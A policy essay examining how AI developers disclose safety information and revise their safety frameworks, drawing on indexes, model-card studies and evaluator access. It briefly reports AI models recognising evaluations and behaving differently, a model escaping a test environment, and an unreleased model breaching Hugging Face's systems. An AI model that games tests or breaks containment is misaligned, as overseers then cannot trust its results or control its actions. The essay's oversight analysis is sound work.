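The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. It gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, including safety benchmarks, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and whistleblower protection, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

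Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades still depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute does not grade spending on the security of model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. It also says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

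Meta's improvement is the most promising sign that a developer responded to the rankings. After the previous edition, the company rose from sixth place to fourth and from a D to a D+. It had run more internal and external evaluations, published a more detailed safety framework and offered bug bounties that covered catastrophic risks. Running more evaluations is a change in conduct, but the institute's account of Meta's progress doesn't link it to the earlier grade. Approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU are another likely cause, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published fuller frameworks over the same period.

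xAI, by contrast, was presumably not worried about its grade. It fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, did not return the survey. Returning it would have been an easy way to improve its score, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators.

The leaders' grades may also be too coarse to put pressure on them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development, and one reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still kept its C+ and its first place. When rivals weaken similar promises at about the same time, their ranking need not change. The companies' retreat did attract bad publicity, including Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The written criticism probably embarrassed them more than the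 grades did.

### Late and missing documents

An index that comes out once or twice a year can easily miss whether a company published its safety results on time. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company withdrew its model over the missing document.

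Both companies relied on a label, "experimental" or "non-frontier". If a model with such a label doesn't need a card, the developer can decide when its duty to publish begins, much as some law schools decided which students would count towards their averages. The companies' own policies don't prevent this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to publishing the factors behind its release decisions only "for major deployments", and Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing evaluation results at all.

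The delay shows that Google was willing to let people use the model before they could read its card. If publication had been a condition of release, managers would have had to hold the model back or finish the card sooner. The delay does not prove that testing was late, because staff may have finished the tests before the release and taken three more weeks to write them up.

Sometimes a developer never publishes the missing document. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful output the company had considered, such as help with crime or unqualified medical advice. Meta released no such report for Llama 4, and Wan and colleagues found no similar list elsewhere. Meta did publish a model card for Llama 4, which included its estimated carbon emissions from training. Someone who checked only whether a card existed would not have noticed that Meta no longer disclosed which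 kinds of harmful output it had considered.

Even a system card published on release day may come too late for dangers that can arise inside the company, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Staff may therefore use a model widely before outsiders finish testing it, and well before the public sees a system card. OpenAI was the only company in the institute's index to explain how outside testing and internal use were related.

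### How well discipline and decoupling fit the record

AI developers face several rankings, which can disagree widely, whereas law schools faced only one that mattered. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models and gave almost half the weight to safety tests and critical risks. xAI scored near 80%, in the same group as Anthropic, although it had scored 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index and later failed the AI Safety Index.

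One reason to trust the *Atlas* score less is that three language models assigned the marks by majority vote. Another is that they judged how complete a document was, not whether it was true. Some of the difference between the scores may also reflect newer documents, since Mamirov and colleagues looked at Grok 4.1 and the Transparency Index had scored Grok 3. Still, a manager at xAI could choose to cite the more flattering score. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes another review, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, of how 13 companies document their models' effects after release.

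It is also unclear who would penalize a developer for a poor rank, as applicants penalized law schools. Perhaps some business customers consult the Transparency Index, which would help explain why IBM and Writer took it so seriously. There is no sign of a comparable penalty for most frontier developers, and OpenAI and Meta let their scores fall a long way. So discipline describes a few companies' reporting quite well, but not the industry as a whole.

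Decoupling, where a company's practice departs from its stated policy, better describes how some companies treat their staff. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. They gave Meta's policy a reasonable score but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising it. Meta can show the policy to outsiders while people who want to speak up face quite different treatment.

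But decoupling cannot easily explain why developers would disclose less. If the documents were only for show, developers could keep them detailed with little effort and continue to make a good impression. Instead, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Meta stopped publishing particular facts. The simplest explanation is that revealing these facts had become risky, because competitors could use them or lawyers could cite them. The economic account of silence therefore explains the decline better than either sociological account, at least for data and computing power.

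The rankings could still affect conduct, since a company might improve its testing because it expects a poor grade. The most convincing evidence would be a developer that added a safety test or postponed a release because of its score. Neither index lists such a case among its main findings.

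## Who uses the disclosures, and can they check them?

Researchers know much more about what AI developers publish than about who reads it. The few studies of readers cover government staff who buy AI systems, programmers who download models, and lawyers and campaigners who try to hold companies to account. None of these studies covers readers of the long system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, so the findings apply to those cards only by analogy.

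### Buyers in local government

American cities and counties buy most of their AI systems from private vendors but remain accountable for what the systems do, so they have a strong reason to read what vendors disclose. In 2023, a group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members. The coalition gives vendors a form called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use, and keeps a public registry of the answers.

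Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale. Sixteen vendors earned the top mark for explaining their product's purpose and limits. But 22 got the lowest mark for their descriptions of training data, and 21 reported no performance results. Most of those 21 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so buyers could not repeat the tests.

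Agency staff wanted different things from the form. Some hoped to judge whether a system was good enough for their city, and one said she always thought about training data because of the risk to women and people of colour. Another did not care how the software worked as long as it solved the problem. The answers rarely let anyone judge quality, so agencies often relied instead on general certificates of a company's security and management practices. No comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour or bias.

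The form was more useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that human reviewers deal with bias, a buyer can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. Vendors were more guarded in public. Several saw the registry as a place to advertise, and some feared that competitors would use public-records laws to read what they told an agency.

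Many vendors also could not answer the questions about training data, because they had built their products on another company's model. A frontier developer's system card could in principle fill this gap, since the developer knows how the model was trained. But buyers got much of their information in these cases by asking follow-up questions, and a small city is far less likely to get answers from OpenAI than from a start-up that wants its business.

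Kuehnert and colleagues partnered with the coalition's leaders and did not measure how often a FactSheet changed a purchase. Their study is good evidence that buyers lack the information they need, but weaker evidence of what they would do with it.

### Programmers who download models

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly a historical record. It covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Of the 74,970 models on the site, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

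Liang and colleagues used a program that searched each card for words typical of each section. The table gives the share of cards in which the program found each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

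Developers described how they had built a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. The inserted text may have made some developers aware of their emissions, but it does not show that anyone had thought about them.

The study also tested whether fuller cards raise downloads. The researchers chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One researcher, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

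In the second batch, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, downloads rose by about the same amount for models with new cards (2.2%) as for the others (2.4%). Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, so the holiday does not explain why the batches differed. The second batch had only 16 models, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

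Even a solid 29% increase would be little evidence that readers reward safety. It would mean that programmers prefer a model they can understand, perhaps because the card explains how to run it. To learn whether readers reward safety, researchers would have to vary the risk information on the card and see which model people chose.

Newer work shows that almost all popular models now have cards, but some of the gaps in them remain. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards in 2025. More than 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 60% covered unsuitable uses.

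Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had some safety-specific content. The researchers counted the safety-related keywords in each card and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity predicted the count much better. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of these keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Qwen models still made up 19.2% of the 500, so thin safety documentation had not prevented them from being widely downloaded.

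This result probably differs from the earlier finding that the most popular models had fuller cards because the two studies made different comparisons. Liang and colleagues compared the top 100 models with tens of thousands of others, many of them presumably small personal projects, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another. Among popular models, there is no sign that downloaders favor developers who write more about safety. How much a developer writes seems to depend on its house style or company policy.

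Counting keywords is a crude method because a card that warns that a model "may generate harmful content" scores even if it reports no tests. Chae and colleagues also criticize the cards for giving such warnings without test results. They add that developers rarely say whether they trained a model on another model's outputs, so a programmer may not know where the model's refusal behavior came from.

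### Seeing without controlling

Lawyers and campaigners might be expected to get more use out of safety documents than programmers do, because finding fault with companies is part of their job. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society between July and October 2023 for *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals* (2024). Each participant chose a type of document, such as a model card or one of Microsoft's Transparency Notes, and commented aloud on a completed example.

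The participants valued the documents but worried that companies wrote them with end users as an afterthought, published them mainly for models that looked good, and used them to shift responsibility onto users. They also worried that reformers relied too heavily on transparency to bring about change. One researcher called transparency "the least controversial thing" that policymakers and civil society could ask for. A lawyer read the note on a product for detecting emotion in text, which the company was selling despite the limitations the note listed. She found those limitations so serious that she doubted listing them was enough.

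Kawakami and colleagues did this work at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company. The sample may therefore have been friendlier to the industry than campaigners in general. The interviews predate most of today's system cards. They record what experienced readers believed about disclosure but don't show how companies responded to it.

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) is a well-known theoretical statement of the participants' worry about transparency. It examines the belief that observing a system produces the knowledge needed to govern it. This is true only if the published facts are legible and readers are competent, interested and able to act on what they learn. The paper lists ten limits of transparency, at least four of which apply to system cards.

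An organisation can be transparent without giving anyone power over it. Ananny and Crawford draw on a distinction between "soft" accountability, where an organisation has to answer for its actions, and "hard" accountability, where somebody can punish it or demand compensation. Readers of the Opus 5.5 card could ask Anthropic to explain the model's poor refusal results in agent settings, but they could not make it retrain the model.

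Checking a disclosure can also require expertise. Most readers can follow the same card's reasoning about biological weapons, but only a specialist could judge whether the model weaknesses it cites would stop someone from making a weapon.

A disclosure describes a system at one moment, and the system can change afterward. Anthropic changed one set of safeguards within two days of releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so anyone who read the card only on release day then had outdated information about those safeguards.

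Finally, a company can hide an important fact among unimportant ones. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made the Fable 5.1 card two hundred pages long for this purpose, but a long document can obscure important facts even when no one intends it to. Few outsiders are likely to have read every part of the card with equal care.

Ananny and Crawford propose examining the people and organisations around the software as well as the software itself. Kawakami's participants wanted similar information, asking who had decided what problem a model should solve and which results had earned staff a promotion. For a frontier developer, the equivalent questions would be who can stop a release and whether anyone has ever done so, which no test of the model would answer.

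### What a check requires

Readers who cannot force a company to act might still catch its errors, but they would need to repeat its tests. Besides the reported percentage, they need the test questions or tasks, the scoring rule, and the exact version of the model, with its safeguards set as they were in the test. In Anthropic's sandbox test, for example, the gap between Opus 5.5's 3.3% and Mythos 5.2's 3.1% is only about four scenarios, which could easily be chance. But readers cannot judge whether the scenarios resemble real work without seeing them.

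Full publication has risks. A developer could train its next model on the published test questions, and detailed tests for weapons knowledge might help somebody build a weapon. The practical solution is to give such material only to a few trusted evaluators, which makes their independence more important.

Repeating a test is least helpful when the developer reports finding nothing. Suppose a trick for getting past a model's safeguards works once in every 1,000 independent attempts. A tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of never seeing it work, and could honestly report no evidence of a flaw. Attackers who make 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So when Anthropic writes that it has seen "no indication" of a dangerous ability, readers need to know how many attempts its testers made, how skilled they were and how long they had.

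Outsiders also need access before release, while the company can still change its plans. They need it even earlier to check for dangers that arise when staff use a model internally. Evaluators must have enough time, and they should have versions with the safeguards removed, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a model is incapable of something or merely refuses to do it.

The last requirement is that the developer cannot overrule the reviewer. This could mean that evaluators can publish their findings without the company's approval, or that they can block the release. Independent publication would make the public record more truthful, but only the power to block a release would let evaluators stop a company that had read the findings and decided to go ahead. That power would need legal backing, such as a statutory audit whose result the company had to accept.

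### What outside evaluators do now

METR's work on Opus 5.5 only partly met these requirements, because METR had only brief access and Anthropic could edit the draft summary. An evaluator with the right to approve the final text can reject false statements, but it is less able to insist on including awkward findings, because it depends on the company's goodwill for access to the next model.

Governments have not had much more leverage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test frontier models before release. The institute publishes evaluation reports and gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run similar tests. But developers choose whether to give it access to a model and can withdraw that access at any time. As of early 2026, the institute could not block a release,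 demand changes or compel a developer to disclose anything. If a developer refused access, nobody had to tell Parliament or the public.

American regulators have much stronger powers over AI medical devices. Rost points out that the Food and Drug Administration reviews a device before it reaches the market and can later order a recall. A manufacturer that dislikes the agency's conclusion cannot stop cooperating and keep selling the device.

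In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same month to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could observe a model during training and internal use, which evaluators who receive the model shortly before release cannot do.

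It is hard to say how far either company has kept its promise. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay, so METR's ten working days with the model probably began before the essay, and that evaluation is better treated as an example of the old arrangement than of the new one. In November METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which suggests that it could see some of the company's internal work by then. But the estimate does not establish that METR had a standing place in the company or could publish whatever it found. There is even less evidence about OpenAI.

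To verify the pledges, an outsider would need to know who the evaluators are, which models and records they can see, who pays them, and whether the company can remove them. Until the companies publish these terms, their pledges are not evidence of how they behave.

### When a model can recognise a test

Better access may not be enough if a model can recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves more cautiously during tests, the reported rate of bad behaviour will be lower than the rate in ordinary use. An independent evaluator who repeats the test exactly will get the same misleading figure.

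A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. But a reader usually cannot tell from a system card how much the recognition affected the results, and the developer may not know either. Anthropic has acknowledged this uncertainty for Mythos 5.2. The uncertainty weakens favourable results more than unfavourable ones, because misbehaviour is a fairly clear warning to the developer even when the model suspects a test.

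Rost builds a broader argument on this problem. He distinguishes six reasons why an overseer may be unable to see what is going on:

- A company keeps information secret for commercial reasons.
- There is more information than the overseer can review.
- Technical committees turn legal terms such as "fairness" into standards that the public can't easily follow.
- The overseer has no reliable way to measure the thing in question. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but nobody can count an AI model's abilities in the same way.
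- The AI system detects the evaluation and adapts to it, which Rost calls adversarial opacity.
- The organisation under scrutiny also sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results. He calls this self-referential opacity, and his example is the voluntary commitments of frontier developers.

Forced disclosure solves the problem of commercial secrecy, and Rost thinks it partly solves the next two problems. It cannot create a method of measurement where none exists. He argues that disclosure fails in the last two cases because the system or company responds to being observed or controls what the observer sees.

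The distinction is useful and fits much of what system cards contain. Anthropic chose the upper threshold for biological weapons, tested Opus 5.5 against it and judged that the model fell short. A longer account of that judgement would not give readers an independent assessment.

Rost offers much weaker evidence that oversight becomes self-referential as AI grows more capable. He compared six arrangements, including American courts' use of sentencing software and the EU's AI Act, and rated each on six criteria from political theory, such as accountability and legitimacy. He made all the ratings himself, using a framework he had designed. The most capable systems in his sample also had the weakest rules, so he cannot tell whether capability or weak rules caused the poor ratings. He acknowledges both problems, and that the apparent trend depends heavily on including the voluntary commitments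 in the sample. He presents his findings as hypotheses for others to test.

Rost writes that a highly capable system whose opacity came from commercial secrecy would count against his theory, and this test is already a problem for it. Frontier developers keep a great deal secret for commercial reasons, as Anthropic's replies to the Transparency Index showed, and a law could require them to disclose much of it. Rost allows that one arrangement can have several kinds of opacity at once, which lets him keep his categories but makes the order he puts them in less convincing.

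He also goes too far in concluding that no external standpoint exists. METR and the AI Security Institute are external, even though developers limit what they can do. Their weakness comes largely from the terms of access, which companies could improve now and legislators could require them to improve. Adversarial opacity is harder to remove, because even an evaluator with full legal powers would need a test that the model could not recognise, or a way to examine the model without relying on its behaviour.

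## Do published safety commitments hold when they become costly?

Readers who cannot repeat a developer's tests can still hold the developer to the promises in its safety framework. A promise about dangerous models is easy to keep until such a model exists, so keeping it for a few years before then is weak evidence that the developer will keep it later.

### Why a promise might bind its author

Breaking a published promise can damage a company's reputation with customers and officials who relied on it, and can anger employees, some of whom may have joined because of the promise. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had meant the original policy to be an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework also risks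 a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

Lost contracts, resignations and fines can make it expensive to break a safety promise, but a company may still break one if keeping it would cost more. Suppose a company has promised to delay a model for safety work, and breaking that promise would cost it $80 million. If the delay would cost $50 million in sales, the company keeps its promise. If a strong rival appears and the delay would now cost $300 million, the company breaks it.

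But a company can revise its own promise. If a revision costs only $20 million in bad press, the company has no financial reason to accept a delay that costs more. It probably avoids the fine too, because it is no longer violating its framework once it has revised it. Staff also lose some leverage. In February 2026 Anthropic widened the channels through which employees can report violations of its policy, but employees can't report a violation of a rule that the company has removed.

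### How much the frameworks promise

A company may not need to break or rewrite a promise that requires very little of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is something a framework should contain, such as a limit on how much risk the company will accept. A framework gets 0% if it omits the item and 100% if it covers it fully, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

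Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. For example, if one developer scores 80% on outside audits and 10% on risk limits, and another scores the reverse, each averages 45%. A framework that combined their best sections would score 80%.

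The gap between 18% and 54% shows that most developers had promised much less than they could have, judging by their peers' promises, but not that developers could keep the stronger promises without large sacrifices. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers considered leading developers. A company that is nowhere near building a dangerous model can promise strict safeguards for one while giving up almost nothing. SaferAI also helped one of the stronger performers, the Emirati company G42, write its framework.

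The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a framework combining the best provisions would score 75%. Board risk committees and internal audits are common in banking, so AI developers could have copied them. Even the combined framework would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this well.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They mostly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Most also left themselves discretion over whether to pause development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its promise.

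The researchers scored what companies wrote, so a company could score well and still break its commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A score also goes out of date when a company rewrites its framework. Anthropic's score of 34% was for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

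### Measuring silent revision

A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common such changes are. Zhu collected the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its revisions, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). Seven of the developers had published more than one version.

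Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which produced 710 entries, each covering one commitment. A commitment is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. Zhu also treats a plain description of current practice as a firm commitment, because it reads as one in a policy.

A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the wording is, what the company will publish or what follows from a test result. Other rewording does not count. Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each commitment, or moved it to another document.

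The last step was to classify each change as announced, partly announced or silent. A change is announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the subject but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. The table gives five examples, all of which weakened a commitment.

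| Developer and date of revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Developer's account | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improving the framework every six months | Discuss it at least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
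| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI speeding up AI progress, with doubling as an example | The same threshold without a figure | Describes its thresholds as "sharpened" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to give researchers and governments access for testing | Outside testing at the company's discretion | Does not mention it | Silent |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause if safeguards fall behind the models | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | Does not mention it | Silent |

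Zhu calculates two rates, which differ in how they treat the partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes and announces four fully, three partly and three not at all. The strict rate is 60% and the lenient rate is 30%.

The real results were close to this example. Developers had published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published none. Of the 392 material changes across the eight pairs, companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate was therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%. Both rates depend on how finely the documents are divided. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, they fell to 49% and 20%.

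Most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Of 306 such changes across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, but the share is still 70% without them. The companies also added 173 commitments, and with these included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. However, a new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one. For example, a duty to publish another report would be a poor substitute for a duty to pause.

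Companies were also less open about weakenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore omitted weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but they more often described weakenings vaguely, as Microsoft did when it wrote of "adjusting" a schedule it had relaxed. Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling, since a company keeping up appearances would describe its additions more readily than its weakenings. But Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to mislead, because the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about what they have just added.

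These figures warrant some caution because Zhu alone wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and the study includes revisions by Anthropic, which makes Claude. When two further Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on which changes counted as announced was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667.

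The lenient rate is especially sensitive to how disputed cases are classified. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined those cases, and it fell mostly because many changes first counted as silent were reclassified as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the finding that companies clearly announce only about a third of their changes is more reliable. Nobody has measured other industries' policies in the same way, so it is unknown whether that share is unusual.

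### Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause

The revision with the most material changes in Zhu's study was Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

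This commitment seems to have affected Anthropic's conduct while keeping it was not too burdensome. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, which it needed to meet the third level, ASL-3. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the cost to the company was reasonable. This is Anthropic's own account, but it links a particular safeguard to the rule that required it.

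In the same month, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard had exempted Anthropic from defending against insiders only if they were highly sophisticated and working for a hostile state. Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, exempted it from defending against sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic published a redline showing the change. Its promise had led the company to build new safeguards, but the company also reduced what the promise required.

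On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral pledge to pause. Under version 2.2, it had promised to stop training a sufficiently capable model until its security reached ASL-3. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also removed a promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them adequately.

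One of Anthropic's three main reasons was that its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would require similar safeguards of all developers once the dangers became clearer, but governments had moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness. The company also thought that a single developer might be unable to meet the higher levels at all. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that protecting models against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined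 the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it argued that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

In place of its old commitments, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, some of which outside experts must review. At least one later change strengthened oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

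Critics were not persuaded, including the AI Safety Index reviewer who blamed the retreat for weakening frameworks elsewhere. Tying safeguards to what competitors do is also open to a more general objection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that when one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for all the others. Version 3.0 no longer requires a pause when rivals are close behind, which is when a pledge to pause matters most.

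Anthropic's reasons are also less new than they first appear. By its own account, it recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. The new information was that help from governments had not arrived. Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so the old promise was never unconditional, though many readers may have thought it was.

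Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. But two weeks earlier it had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, which would have brought new duties. This timing does not show why Anthropic changed the policy, because a company would want to change its rules before they applied whether it had learned they were unworkable or wanted to avoid the burden of following them.

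Anthropic openly disclosed the end of the pledge, and the SaferAI researchers, who criticised unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, cite its explanation as an example of greater openness. But it published no redline for version 3.0, as it had for five other revisions. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words but fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes, partly announced 31 and omitted 27. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the second level provided.

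A plain list of 86 changes would probably have been much shorter than the account Anthropic published. Anthropic could fairly object that a redline of a complete rewrite would help nobody, because it would mark almost every line.

### OpenAI's rules before and after an incident

OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its Preparedness Framework. Under the original framework, it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken suitable steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could adjust its requirements in response to a rival only if overall risk did not increase.

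OpenAI stated in its changelog that it might adjust its safeguards in this way. But its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk, while Zhu found that 30 of the 32 material changes to existing commitments weakened them. The changelog also did not mention a new footnote, which says that smaller or modified versions of a model ordinarily need no extra safeguards if the original model is below the "high" threshold.

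In August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision of its framework after an unreleased model breached Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had already changed several safety practices. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, with a computing overhead of about 20%. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage of development and acknowledged that the requirements slowed its releases.

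Anthropic loosened its commitments because it expected them to become too expensive, whereas OpenAI accepted stricter and more expensive practices after a breach. OpenAI's written framework may have contributed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the breach, and early evidence that its Astra model might meet the framework's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A threshold chosen in advance makes such evidence harder to dismiss. But the breach alone could have produced the same response, since it embarrassed OpenAI publicly and revealed a weakness in how the company contained its models.

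A company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches the top threshold knows more than it ever has, but it also has more to gain from looser rules. Describing new practices does not resolve this problem. If OpenAI describes a safeguard in a post but does not commit to it in the framework, it can later drop the safeguard without revising any promise.

### Telling learning from erosion

Some revisions to safety commitments are sensible. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That is a plausible lesson from experience, but the change also made the rule easier to keep, as weakening the commitment would. Sensible revisions and erosion are alike in this way because both usually begin with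 a requirement that the company has found difficult.

A company that revised its commitments only to correct mistakes would probably strengthen some and weaken others. Zhu found that more than half of the changes to existing commitments were strengthenings in both Meta's and Google DeepMind's 2026 revisions, compared with only 4 of 60 in Anthropic's version 3.0. This is not conclusive, because a company whose first framework promised too much would mostly weaken its commitments even if it were only correcting mistakes.

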